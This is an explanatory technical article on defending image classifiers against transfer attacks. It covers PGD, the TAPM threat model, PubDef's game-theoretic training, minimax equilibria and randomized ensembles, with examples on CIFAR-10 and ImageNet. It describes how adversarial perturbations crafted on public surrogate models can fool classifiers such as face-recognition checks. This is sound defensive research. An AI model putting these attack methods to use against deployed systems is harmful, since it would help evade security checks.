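# Game-theoretic adversarial training against transfer attacks, and its cost in clean accuracy

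## Transfer attacks, white-box attacks and the two accuracies

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Small changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the classifier return a wrong label, and an attacker can compute such changes to get past a face-recognition check. Attackers often have no copy of the classifier they want to fool. They can still find a change that fools a different model that does the same job, then submit the altered picture in the hope that it fools the target too. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

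Some defences treat transfer attacks as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a model and an algorithm for crafting the attack, and the defender trains a classifier meant to do well against any such choice. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known defence of this kind, also called PubDef. Its main attraction is that the defended classifier stays nearly as accurate on ordinary images as an undefended one, which older methods do not achieve. How useful this is depends on what we assume the attacker can do.

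Nearly all the experiments use three public collections of labelled images:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cats and trucks.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures at the same size, in 100 finer classes.
- ImageNet, in its usual version for classification, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Adversarial examples and how PGD finds them

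Let $x$ be an image, written as a long list of numbers, let $y$ be its correct label, and let $f$ be the classifier. An adversarial example is an altered image $x'$ for which

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y.$$

The ℓ∞ norm on the left is the largest change to any single number in the list. Image files store each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255, so the common bound $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the scale. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture at once. Some work bounds the ℓ2 norm instead, which is the straight-line length of the whole change, and so permits larger changes to a few values. Both norms are crude measures of whether a person would notice the change.

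To find a good change, the attacker needs a measure of how badly the model is doing. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ provides one: it is high when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses this information over and over. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

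$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

For each colour value, the sign function keeps the gradient's direction and discards its size, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$, up or down. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the bound back to the nearest limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a bound of 8, starting from a random point near the original image. If a value starts at its original 120 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and the projection holds it at 128 for the remaining three steps.

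PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based methods will not do much better, though a rare point with a much higher loss could still exist.

### Why a change crafted on one model fools another

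In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar algorithm on one model, the surrogate, to create inputs that will fool another classifier, the target. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, fooled the commercial image-labelling service Clarifai.com this way. They didn't know its model or its training data, and its set of labels differed considerably from their surrogates' set.

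Transfer attacks do not always succeed, however, and their success rate depends heavily on the pair of models and the attack algorithm. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, crafted examples on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a generous bound of 16/255. A plain iterative attack, essentially PGD without the random start, fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. The same images fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a transformer, only 7.5%. With GRA, one of many algorithms designed for transfer, the rates rose to 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT. A defender who tests against one weak combination of models and algorithm therefore learns very little.

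Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple account of what makes a pairing work. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss and $\hat g$ that of the surrogate's. A small change $\delta$ raises the target's loss by roughly $\delta \cdot g$. The attacker cannot compute $g$, so they push as far as the bound allows along $\hat g$. Under an ℓ2 bound this means $\delta = \epsilon\, \hat g / \|\hat g\|_2$, and substituting it gives

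$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \, \|g\|_2 \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who holds the target's own weights has $\cos\varphi = 1$. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.5 yields half the damage, and one whose gradient is perpendicular to the target's yields none, at least to this approximation. A defender therefore has two things to work on: the steepness of the target's loss, and its alignment with the models an attacker might use. Demontis and colleagues add a property of the surrogate alone. If its loss surface is erratic, PGD may climb a local peak that the target does not share.

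In an exception to the formula, Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples (those meant to produce any wrong label) transferred well between their ImageNet models even though the models' gradients were almost perpendicular. The models' decision boundaries, the surfaces at which a model's answer changes from one label to another, did line up. The gradient formula describes an infinitesimal change to the input, whereas a real attack moves the input some distance.

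We can picture an image as a dot on a sheet of paper, with a line to its right. The surrogate labels dots left of the line "cat" and dots right of it "dog". The target has its own line, slightly tilted and a little further away. The attacker sees only the surrogate's line and pushes the dot rightward. If they stop just past that line, the dot lands in the narrow gap between the two, and only the surrogate misclassifies it. If the perturbation bound lets them push further, the dot crosses the target's line too, and both models misclassify it.

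Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured those distances for networks that read handwritten digits. In the direction of the attack, the surrogate's boundary lay an average of 1.64 ℓ2 units from the image, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. Their attack could move an image by 5 units, which left plenty of room to cross both boundaries. An early form of adversarial training on the target widened the gap to 0.63, still much too small to stop the transfer.

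They also counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which an image could be attacked, and found that the models shared some of them, though the number varied a lot. For two simple fully connected networks, about 44 directions on average fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the averages were about 15 and 2.

The most useful result in that paper for a defender is a counterexample, a variant of the digit data that Tramèr and colleagues built. On it, adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although direct attacks worked on both. So a model can resist transfer attacks without resisting direct ones. In the picture, the defender may only need to move the target's line away in the directions in which surrogates push examples, leaving it close elsewhere. Nobody has a complete theory of when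 this works. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several further explanations of transfer, including the models' capacity and their reliance on shared fragile features, and reports conflicting results on whether "flatter" adversarial examples transfer better.

### What the attacker can reach, and what the operator can do about it

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can run PGD on the target directly. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and says the main reason to study such attacks is to test systems against the worst case. Operators can defend against them by keeping the model on their own servers and the weights secret.

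An attacker without the model's weights may still be able to submit many inputs and read the outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If they contain only a label, the attacker can search along the decision boundary. Recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per success, according to NIST. The operator can withhold the scores, limit the number of queries, and monitor for suspicious series of them. These measures make query-based attacks slower and easier to notice but do not rule them out.

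An attacker who has only a surrogate model prepares the altered picture on that surrogate, without querying the operator's model. The operator receives the picture among thousands of ordinary ones, so withholding information about the model or counting queries doesn't stop the attack. The operator could screen incoming pictures for tampering, but NIST reports that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a classifier that withstands them. The remaining option is to harden the model itself.

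### White-box adversarial training and the two accuracies

The standard way to harden a model is to train it on attacks against itself. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the permitted change to each image that increases the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses weights that keep the average loss low despite those changes. In practice the two steps alternate. For each batch of training images, the defender runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with the altered versions while keeping the correct labels, and updates the weights. The update makes the old adversarial examples out of date, so the defender generates new ones for the next batch. This procedure, called white-box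 adversarial training, aims to protect the model against every change within the bound, including those from transfer attacks.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack, so it is meaningful only when the attacker is specified. For example, one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but a 20-step PGD attack computed from its own weights reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples crafted on an independently trained copy hardened in the same way, and 86.0% on examples from a copy with ordinary training. Below, adversarial accuracy refers to the most successful attack among those considered, unless the text names a particular one.

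The gap between those last two figures is also a reason for defenders to prepare for attacks crafted on adversarially trained surrogates, and not only on ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that changes crafted on adversarially trained models transfer more widely because they tend to hit general features that many different networks use. The public release of robust models has given attackers better surrogates.

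Making a model robust has usually lowered its clean accuracy. With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy. An operator whose system receives clean inputs nearly all the time may not accept the lower accuracy, which is the reason for defending against a narrower set of attacks.

### The TAPM threat model

Sitawarin and colleagues call their narrower set "transfer attacks with public models", or TAPM. The attacker may take any publicly available model for the same task, with full access to its weights, and run any known attack algorithm on it. This takes little skill and, because sites host pretrained models, few resources. An attack is a pair $(S, A)$ of a public surrogate $S$ and an algorithm $A$. It turns a test image $x$ with label $y$ into $x_{\text{adv}} = A(S, (x, y))$ within the bound, and succeeds if the target $T$, which is not itself public,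 returns a label other than $y$.

The attacker knows neither the target's weights nor its training set. Two further restrictions apply, and Sitawarin and colleagues give reasons for each:

- The attacker may not train or fine-tune a network. A suitable training set may not be public, or the expertise and computing power may cost more than the attack would bring in.
- The attacker may submit one or more adversarial inputs but may not run a query-based attack. In tasks such as authentication or malware detection a failed attempt can expose the attacker at once, and elsewhere the operator can put other defences against queries in place.

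By default, the defender knows the same public models as the attacker. For scoring, Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the defence and picks the single pair $(S, A)$ that lowers the target's accuracy most over the whole test set. This assumption is cautious but not the most cautious possible, because an attacker who could choose the best pair for each image would do at least as well, and probably better.

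In their summary of the work, *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), the same researchers acknowledge that TAPM is a weaker threat model than the usual ones. They defend it because the attack it describes takes the fewest resources to carry out, so they expect it to be the most common.

NIST describes the typical transfer attacker as someone who trains a substitute model, which TAPM forbids. In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) compared published attacks by what the attacker knew, and found that information about the training data or the training process can make up for most of what an attacker loses by not seeing the target. An operator whose training data is public or easy to imitate therefore has little reason to rely on this ban. The ban is also somewhat artificial in the benchmark experiments, which assume that the attacker does not train a surrogate, although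 anyone can download CIFAR-10 and train one. On the other hand, most public CIFAR-10 models were trained on the same images as the target, which probably makes them better surrogates than an attacker would find for a company's private task.

There is little field evidence on which attacks will be common. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. This fits the view that real attackers prefer simple methods to white-box ones, but it also suggests that many of them will not use gradients from a public surrogate model either. A bound of 8 levels per colour value also doesn't cover changes such as cropping.

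## The game between attacker and defender, and what its equilibrium guarantees

A TAPM attacker picks one surrogate and one algorithm, so with $s$ surrogates and $a$ algorithms there are $s \cdot a$ options. Because this list is short, Sitawarin and colleagues can write the game as a table and apply results from game theory.

### The simple game

In their first version, the simple game, the defender trains $s \cdot a$ models, one against each of the attacker's options. Model $T_i$ learns from ordinary images and from copies altered by attack $i$. Its weights minimise

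$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)\big].$$

Unlike in white-box adversarial training, $x_{\text{adv}}$ comes from a fixed public model and stays the same throughout.

The attacker picks an attack, and the defender picks a model to classify the attacked images. The defender's payoff is the share of these images that the model labels correctly. The attacker's payoff is the negative of that share, so the game is zero-sum.

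Consider an invented case with two surrogates and one algorithm, where the entries are accuracies in per cent:

| | Attack from S1 | Attack from S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model T1 | 95 | 50 |
| Model T2 | 60 | 90 |

If the defender always uses T1, the attacker can use S2 and hold accuracy to 50%. If the defender always uses T2, the attacker can use S1 and hold it to 60%. The attacker has the same problem, because a defender who knows S1 is coming uses T1 and gets 95%, and one who knows S2 is coming uses T2 and gets 90%. In every cell, one of the players can do better by switching.

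The way out is for the defender to toss a weighted coin for each incoming picture, using T1 with probability $p$ and T2 otherwise. Expected accuracy is then

$$95p + 60(1-p) = 60 + 35p \quad \text{against S1},$$
$$50p + 90(1-p) = 90 - 40p \quad \text{against S2}.$$

The attacker will choose whichever expression is lower. One rises with $p$ and the other falls, so the defender does best at $p = 0.4$, where both equal 74%.

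The attacker can do the same calculation. If they use S1 with probability $q$, T1's accuracy is $50 + 45q$ percent and T2's is $90 - 30q$ percent. These are equal at $q = 8/15$, where the accuracy is again 74%. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and 74 is the value of the game.

The defender can announce the 0.4 and still get 74%, as long as the attacker cannot predict each toss. But 74% is an average over tosses and images, and it assumes that the attacker does not pick the best surrogate for each image separately. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that an attacker who needs only one success in several independent attempts has an easier time against a classifier that is right only some of the time. This is a further problem here,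 because TAPM lets the attacker submit more than one input.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has such an equilibrium. If $R$ is the table of payoffs and $\pi_D$ and $\pi_A$ are the players' probabilities, then

$$\max_{\pi_D} \min_{\pi_A} \pi_D^\top R\, \pi_A = \min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \pi_D^\top R\, \pi_A.$$

It makes no difference which player reveals their probabilities first. For larger tables, we can find the solution with a linear program that maximises $r$ subject to the defender's mixture scoring at least $r$ against every attack. Standard solvers do this quickly.

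Sitawarin and colleagues filled in a payoff table for four public models, with PGD as the only attack algorithm, and four defended models. The diagonal entries were large, as expected, because each defended model had trained on the attack it was paired with there. The value of the game was 73.0%.

### One network against all the attacks

The 73.0% is the best that a defender can guarantee with those four specialists and nothing else. In the second version, the complex game, the defender may choose any weights at all. If the attacker uses attack $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the defender trains a single network to minimise

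$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{s \cdot a} \pi_i\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv},i}, y)\Big].$$

Sitawarin and colleagues first assumed, naively, that the attacker was equally likely to use any of the four attacks. The resulting network scored 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against them. Its lowest score is 17.4 points above the value of the simple game, and the defender doesn't need to randomize.

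The improvement comes from adding a better row to the table. Suppose the defender in our invented example finds a third model, T3, that scores 90% against both surrogates. The value of the game rises from 74 to 90, and the defender can use T3 every time. No mix of T1 and T2 can guarantee more than 74%. In the real case, learning to resist one surrogate evidently interfered little with resisting the other three, so a single network that learned to resist all four did better than any random choice among networks that had each learned to resist one.

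### Does the minimax theorem still apply?

Sitawarin and colleagues remark that the payoff in the complex game is no longer linear in $\pi$, so von Neumann's theorem no longer applies. They say that an equilibrium may exist, but that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for computing it.

Fix a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\text{acc}_i(\theta)$ be its accuracy under attack $i$. An attacker who mixes with probabilities $\pi$ holds it to an average of

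$$\sum_i \pi_i\, \text{acc}_i(\theta),$$

which is perfectly linear in $\pi$. The non-linearity appears only when the defender retrains for each new $\pi$, because the weights then depend on $\pi$ too. That happens in ordinary table games as well. In the 2×2 case the defender's best reply to $q$ earns the larger of $50 + 45q$ and $90 - 30q$, which is V-shaped, and von Neumann's theorem holds regardless.

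The minimax theorem may not apply to the complex game as stated, because the game confines the defender to one network. The theorem needs a set of score pairs without gaps, and the pairs that single networks can reach may have gaps between them. For example, suppose two networks score (95, 50) and (60, 90). Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average score of (77.5, 70). Averaging their weights may not, because it produces a third network that might score almost anything.

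Randomising over networks fills the gaps. If the defender draws $\theta$ from a distribution $\mu$, the payoff is linear in $\mu$ as well as in $\pi$, and

$$\sup_{\mu} \min_i \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}[\text{acc}_i(\theta)] = \min_{\pi} \sup_{\theta} \sum_i \pi_i\, \text{acc}_i(\theta).$$

This holds under fairly mild conditions:

- The attacker's list is finite, and the attacks on it do not depend on which network the defender draws.
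- The attacker may know $\mu$ but not the outcome of the draw.

The "sup" means that the defender can get as close to the value as they like, though perhaps not reach it exactly. On a real computer even this caveat disappears. Weights have a limited number of digits, so a given architecture allows only finitely many networks, and we are back to a table with an absurd number of rows. The optimal lottery needs at most $s \cdot a$ of them. (Sitawarin and colleagues get an equilibrium by a related route, in a footnote: restrict $\pi$ to a grid, and Nash's theorem applies, but the number of defence models grows exponentially in $s \cdot a$.)

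An equilibrium therefore exists if the defender may randomise. Finding one is difficult, because the defender's best reply to $\pi$ is the best of all possible networks, and no training method is guaranteed to find that network. The possible gain is also small. The single network is already 90.4% accurate against the most damaging of the four attacks, so a perfect lottery over networks could add less than ten points.

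A finite list of attacks also makes it possible to replace the random classifier with a deterministic one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to do this by fixing several random draws in advance, running all of them on each input, and returning the majority label. With high probability, the loss under attack stays close to that of the random classifier, provided that the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of attacks. Going from ten attacks to a thousand therefore triples the number of draws needed. Majority voting works because a label that is right in 90% of draws almost always wins a large vote, but it doesn't help with images on which most draws are wrong.

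### When the attacker can choose any change

Most of the theory concerns a harder game, where the attacker can move each input anywhere within the bound. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies this game for two classes, with a small penalty on the attacker either for each input they alter or for the distance they move it. It proves that no equilibrium exists if both players must make a fixed choice.

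An attacker who incurs a penalty for each alteration will leave most inputs alone, pushing only the cats close to the classifier's boundary over to the dog side, and the nearby dogs over to the cat side. The strip just inside the cat side now contains only dogs, so the defender should relabel it "dog". That moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Even a small penalty matters, because without one an attacker may as well push every input towards the boundary, whether or not this causes an error. Pinot and colleagues give an example in which the defender then has no reason to move the boundary.

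In this game, an attack that has to work on an unknown classifier always does strictly less damage than one tailored to a known classifier. Pinot and colleagues call this "no free lunch for transferable attacks".

They also prove that the defender can always improve on a fixed classifier by randomising. For any classifier $h_1$, let $h_2$ be the best classifier for data altered by the best attack on $h_1$. Choosing randomly between the two, with enough weight on $h_1$, does strictly better in the worst case than using $h_1$ alone. In a small illustrated example, eight attacks succeed against the original boundary. Adversarial training prevents five of these but allows four new ones, leaving seven. Randomising lowers the expected number to 6.5.

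In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Pinot and colleagues, a lottery that chose between two networks with probabilities of 80% and 20% kept 55% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack adapted to the lottery, against 42% for one adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was 80%, against 83% for the single network. The gain in robustness did not hold under better attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that such results gave a false sense of security. A good attack on a lottery should find a harmful change whenever one exists for an image that all the networks classify correctly, and the original attacks did not always do so. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then examined when random ensembles are useful at all. The theorem of Pinot and colleagues still holds, but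 it does not give the size of the improvement.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both players randomise and drop the attacker's penalty. In their opening example, half of the data sits at 0 with the label −1, and a quarter sits at each of −1 and +1 with the label +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. Classifier $f_1$ predicts +1 only to the left of −½, and $f_2$ only to the right of +½. Each has a clean accuracy of 75%, since it misclassifies one of the two outer groups.

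Each classifier has zero accuracy under attack. Against $f_1$, the attacker moves the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0, and $f_1$ already gets the points at +1 wrong. If the defender instead chooses between $f_1$ and $f_2$ by tossing a fair coin, the attacker can move each point at 0 left or right, but either move fools only one of the two classifiers. Accuracy under attack rises to 25%. If the attacker always moved these points right, the defender could always use $f_1$ and get 50%. So the attacker must also choose the direction by tossing a fair coin, and these two strategies form an equilibrium.

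The general theorem is that this game has no duality gap:

$$\inf_{\mu} \max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}\big] = \max_{Q} \inf_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the defender's distribution over classifiers and $Q$ is any distribution of inputs that the attacker can produce within the bound. It holds for a bounded loss that satisfies a weak continuity condition in the input, and ordinary neural networks with the plain error rate qualify if a tie counts as an error. The attacker's optimum always exists. The defender's may only be approximate, unless they choose from a finite set of classifiers or meet some further conditions.

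This changes what we should conclude from "no free lunch". When both sides randomise optimally, keeping the classifier secret doesn't help the defender, because an attacker who commits first without seeing it does as much damage as one who knows the defender's probabilities. TAPM looks so much better for the defender because its attacker has only a list of ready-made attacks, whereas the attacker in the theorem can use the best possible distribution of perturbations and has unlimited computing power to find it. PubDef depends on real attackers being more like the one in TAPM.

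Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by just over one point, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues later judged the training methods in both this paper and Pinot's inadequate, citing Dbouk and Shanbhag.

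### When is a lottery worth having?

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact answer. Let $R(h)$ be a classifier's error rate under the best attack. For a lottery over classifiers,

$$R(\text{lottery}) = \text{average } R(h) - \text{average gap}.$$

The gap for an image is the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool if it were used alone, minus the highest probability of fooling the drawn classifier with any one change to the image. If two networks are equally likely to be drawn and the attacker can fool either one, but never both with the same change, the gap is $1 - ½ = ½$. The lottery beats its best member only if the average gap exceeds the amount by which the average member is worse than the best one. Including a poor classifier is therefore fine if the changes that fool it are different enough from those that fool the others.

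The same calculation applies to our invented table, where the worst-case error is 50% for T1 and 40% for T2, or 44% on average with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The lottery's error is 26%, which is 18 points lower because the attacker must choose one surrogate before the random draw.

With only two classes, however, the defender doesn't need to randomize. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any random classifier, there is a deterministic one at least as robust. It answers "+1" whenever the random classifier's probability of answering "+1" is above some threshold. In Meunier's example, one such threshold gives a classifier that always answers "−1" and scores 50% under attack, twice the score of randomizing between $f_1$ and $f_2$. This classifier was unavailable earlier only because the defender had just $f_1$ and $f_2$ to choose from.

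The result fails with more than two classes, and CIFAR-10 has ten. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite a small example in which the best possible classifier is random. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study the multiclass case and concluded that randomisation can be crucial. How much it would help real image classifiers remains unclear.

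### Mixing ready-made defences

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) return to a finite payoff table in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*. Their method, GaME, measures each of a set of defences already built by others against a list of attacks, then solves a linear program for the best probabilities of choosing each defence. The attacker is stronger than in TAPM because they know the weights of every defence and lack only the knowledge of which defence is randomly chosen.

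The CIFAR-10 experiment used seven defences, including two that apply random transformations to the input, two adversarially trained networks and two spiking neural networks (an architecture loosely modelled on biological neurons). It tested 28 attacks, one on each defence and one on each pair of defences. Attacks on a single defence usually transferred badly to the others, with an average success rate of about 22%, which makes a lottery over the defences attractive. In equilibrium, the attacker mostly used attacks on pairs, typically of two different architectures.

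The best single defence scored 45% against its worst attack. Choosing a single defence at random scored 56.4% with the optimal probabilities and 51.6% with equal ones. GaME can also draw a group of defences and combine their answers. With groups of up to four, this raised the score to 62.9%, with 93.7% clean accuracy. Rathbun and colleagues claim 63% robustness and 96.2% clean accuracy, but in their full results the 96.2% belongs to a different ensemble, which scored 61.2% under attack.

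The table was built from 800 images per attack and tested on 200 others. In a check that varied the number of images, the predicted value and the measured accuracy differed by 1.7 points on average, so a value computed on one set of images carries over well to new images. But both sets used the same 28 attacks, so the test doesn't measure how well the value carries over to new attacks.

GaME also accounts for clean accuracy. Some versions let the defender reject an input as adversarial, and a defender who rejected every input would be perfectly robust but useless. Rathbun and colleagues therefore add an "identity attack", which leaves the image unchanged. This makes clean accuracy one more column in the table, so the defender has to protect it along with accuracy under the other attacks.

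Including the identity attack protects clean accuracy when clean accuracy is at risk of being the worst column. With rejection allowed, the ensembles scored 82.3% under attack and about 83% on clean images, so the identity attack was probably constraining the defender. Without rejection, it has very little effect. The lottery over single defences had a clean accuracy of 85.8%, nearly 30 points above the value of the game. An attacker at equilibrium would never use the identity attack, so raising clean accuracy further would not improve the linear program's objective. The equal lottery had a higher clean accuracy, at 89.3%.

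### The unknown target, from the attacker's side

In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) ask what an attacker should do without any access to the target, even through queries. They assume the attacker knows a hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the target, such as all networks of a certain architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. Unlike a TAPM attacker, this one may train models.

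The attacker trains a generator $g$, a network that takes an image $x$, its label $y$ and some random noise $z$, and outputs an altered image within the bound. Alongside it they train a classifier $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$ that tries to label the altered images correctly. The objective is

$$\max_{g} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y,z}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)), y)\big].$$

The inner minimum corresponds to the classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ that is hardest to attack. If the generator can cause a high loss on that classifier, it causes at least as high a loss on every other classifier in $\mathcal{F}$, including the unknown target.

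The central proposition is that the max and the min can be swapped, so the game has an equilibrium with a fixed classifier and a random generator. This requires a convex loss $\ell$, a convex distance measure, a generator flexible enough to represent any permitted attack, and a convex class $\mathcal{F}$. The last condition means that if two classifiers belong to the class, so does the classifier that averages their outputs. Linear classifiers satisfy it because averaging their weights averages their outputs, and the class of all possible functions satisfies it too. In binary classification with a linear classifier, the optimal attack shifts each class towards the other by the maximum distance allowed.

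Neural networks with a fixed architecture do not form a convex class. The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit that outputs its input if this is positive and zero otherwise. With a weight of 1, the network computes $\max(0, x)$, and with a weight of −1 it computes $\max(0, -x)$. The average of the two outputs is $|x|/2$, a V shape that no network with one such unit can produce. Averaging the weights instead gives a weight of 0 and a network that always outputs zero. Two hidden units would be enough to produce the V. A larger network can reproduce the average of smaller ones in this way, which is roughly why Bose and colleagues describe neural networks as "almost convex". They expect networks to approximate the equilibrium, but they leave a proof for networks alone outside the scope of their paper.

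The second difficulty, which a larger network would not fix, is that the proposition applies to convex losses, and accuracy is not one. For a convex loss, averaging two classifiers' outputs is at least as good as choosing one of them at random, so the defender does not need to randomize. This can fail badly for accuracy. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag construct two classifiers whose average does worse under attack than either of them alone, whereas choosing one at random is never worse than using the weaker one. Meunier and colleagues make the related point that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack.

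Bose and colleagues report that their attack achieved average relative improvements of 30% over earlier methods against undefended models and 47% against robust ones. To get the strongest attacks, they had to add a term that rewards the training classifier for classifying ordinary images correctly, since real targets do this well. These attacks come from a trained generator, so they fall outside TAPM's list.

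### What the value of the game leaves out

The minimax theorem guarantees a minimum accuracy only against the attacks in the table. If we add a third surrogate to our invented example, and T1 and T2 both score 30% against it, the value of the game falls from 74% to 30%. The defender could not have predicted this from the original four numbers. The defence may still hold against new attacks if they resemble the old ones closely enough, but only experiments can show whether it does.

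PubDef also does not compute an equilibrium. It trains one network, with the attacks weighted by simple rules. We can still find what a fixed network guarantees against a finite list of attacks by measuring it against each one and taking the lowest score, which is 90.4% in the four-attack case. An equilibrium would add an upper limit, which would show whether a better network or lottery is possible, but nobody has computed that limit for PubDef.

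More important for an operator, the payoff is calculated only from attacked images, although the training loss also includes a term for ordinary images, with as much weight as all the attacks together. A better payoff can therefore come with lower clean accuracy. In Meunier's example, the classifier that always outputs "−1" has a payoff of 50%, compared with 25% for the lottery, but on clean data it scores 50% and the lottery scores 75%.

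An operator who expects a fraction $\rho$ of inputs to be attacks would rather maximise

$$(1-\rho) \times \text{clean accuracy} + \rho \times \text{adversarial accuracy}.$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pinot and colleagues, an undefended network scored 88% on clean images and 0% under white-box attack, while an adversarially trained one scored 83% and 42%. The adversarially trained network has higher overall accuracy only if $\rho$, the fraction of inputs that are attacked, exceeds 5/47, or about 11%. Few systems face attacks nearly that often. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops to a little over 1%.

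## Ensemble adversarial training and the open competition of 2017

Defenders were training on adversarial examples from fixed models well before PubDef. An early version of this method appeared in 2017 to fix a low-compute form of adversarial training that made models look more robust than they were. Later that year, a public competition tested the method against attacks written by outsiders.

### A model that weakens its own training attacks

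White-box adversarial training is expensive because every PGD step needs a full pass forward and backward through the network, and early attempts to use it on ImageNet had failed. The cheap alternative is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which takes a single step of the maximum size:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio had trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on a variant of this attack that steps towards the least likely label. The network withstood single-step attacks, but multi-step attacks still fooled it. Because multi-step attacks rarely transferred between models, the researchers concluded that the network should also resist attackers who lacked its weights.

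Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a low training loss does not guarantee robustness. The loss can be low because there is no harmful change near the image, or because there is one but the gradient at the image points away from it. They call the second case a degenerate minimum.

Suppose a single colour value is 120, the bound is 16, and the model's loss is high anywhere above 130. Training should lower that loss, but it can instead leave the loss above 130 unchanged and alter it slightly around 120, so that it rises as the colour value falls. FGSM follows the slope at 120 and changes the value to 104, which produces an easy image. The training loss is now low, but the loss above 130 is as high as before.

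Something like this had happened to Inception v3. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradient was longer on average (0.17, against 0.10 for the ordinary network), so it was mostly pointing in directions that did little to increase the loss.

As a result, an attacker did better without the network's weights than with them. A single-step attack computed on the trained network itself caused an error rate of 26.6%, while the same attack computed on an undefended Inception v4 caused 36.3%. This was possible because the loss curved sharply close to the image. The gradient formula for transfer attacks, which rules out such a result, assumes that the loss is roughly linear.

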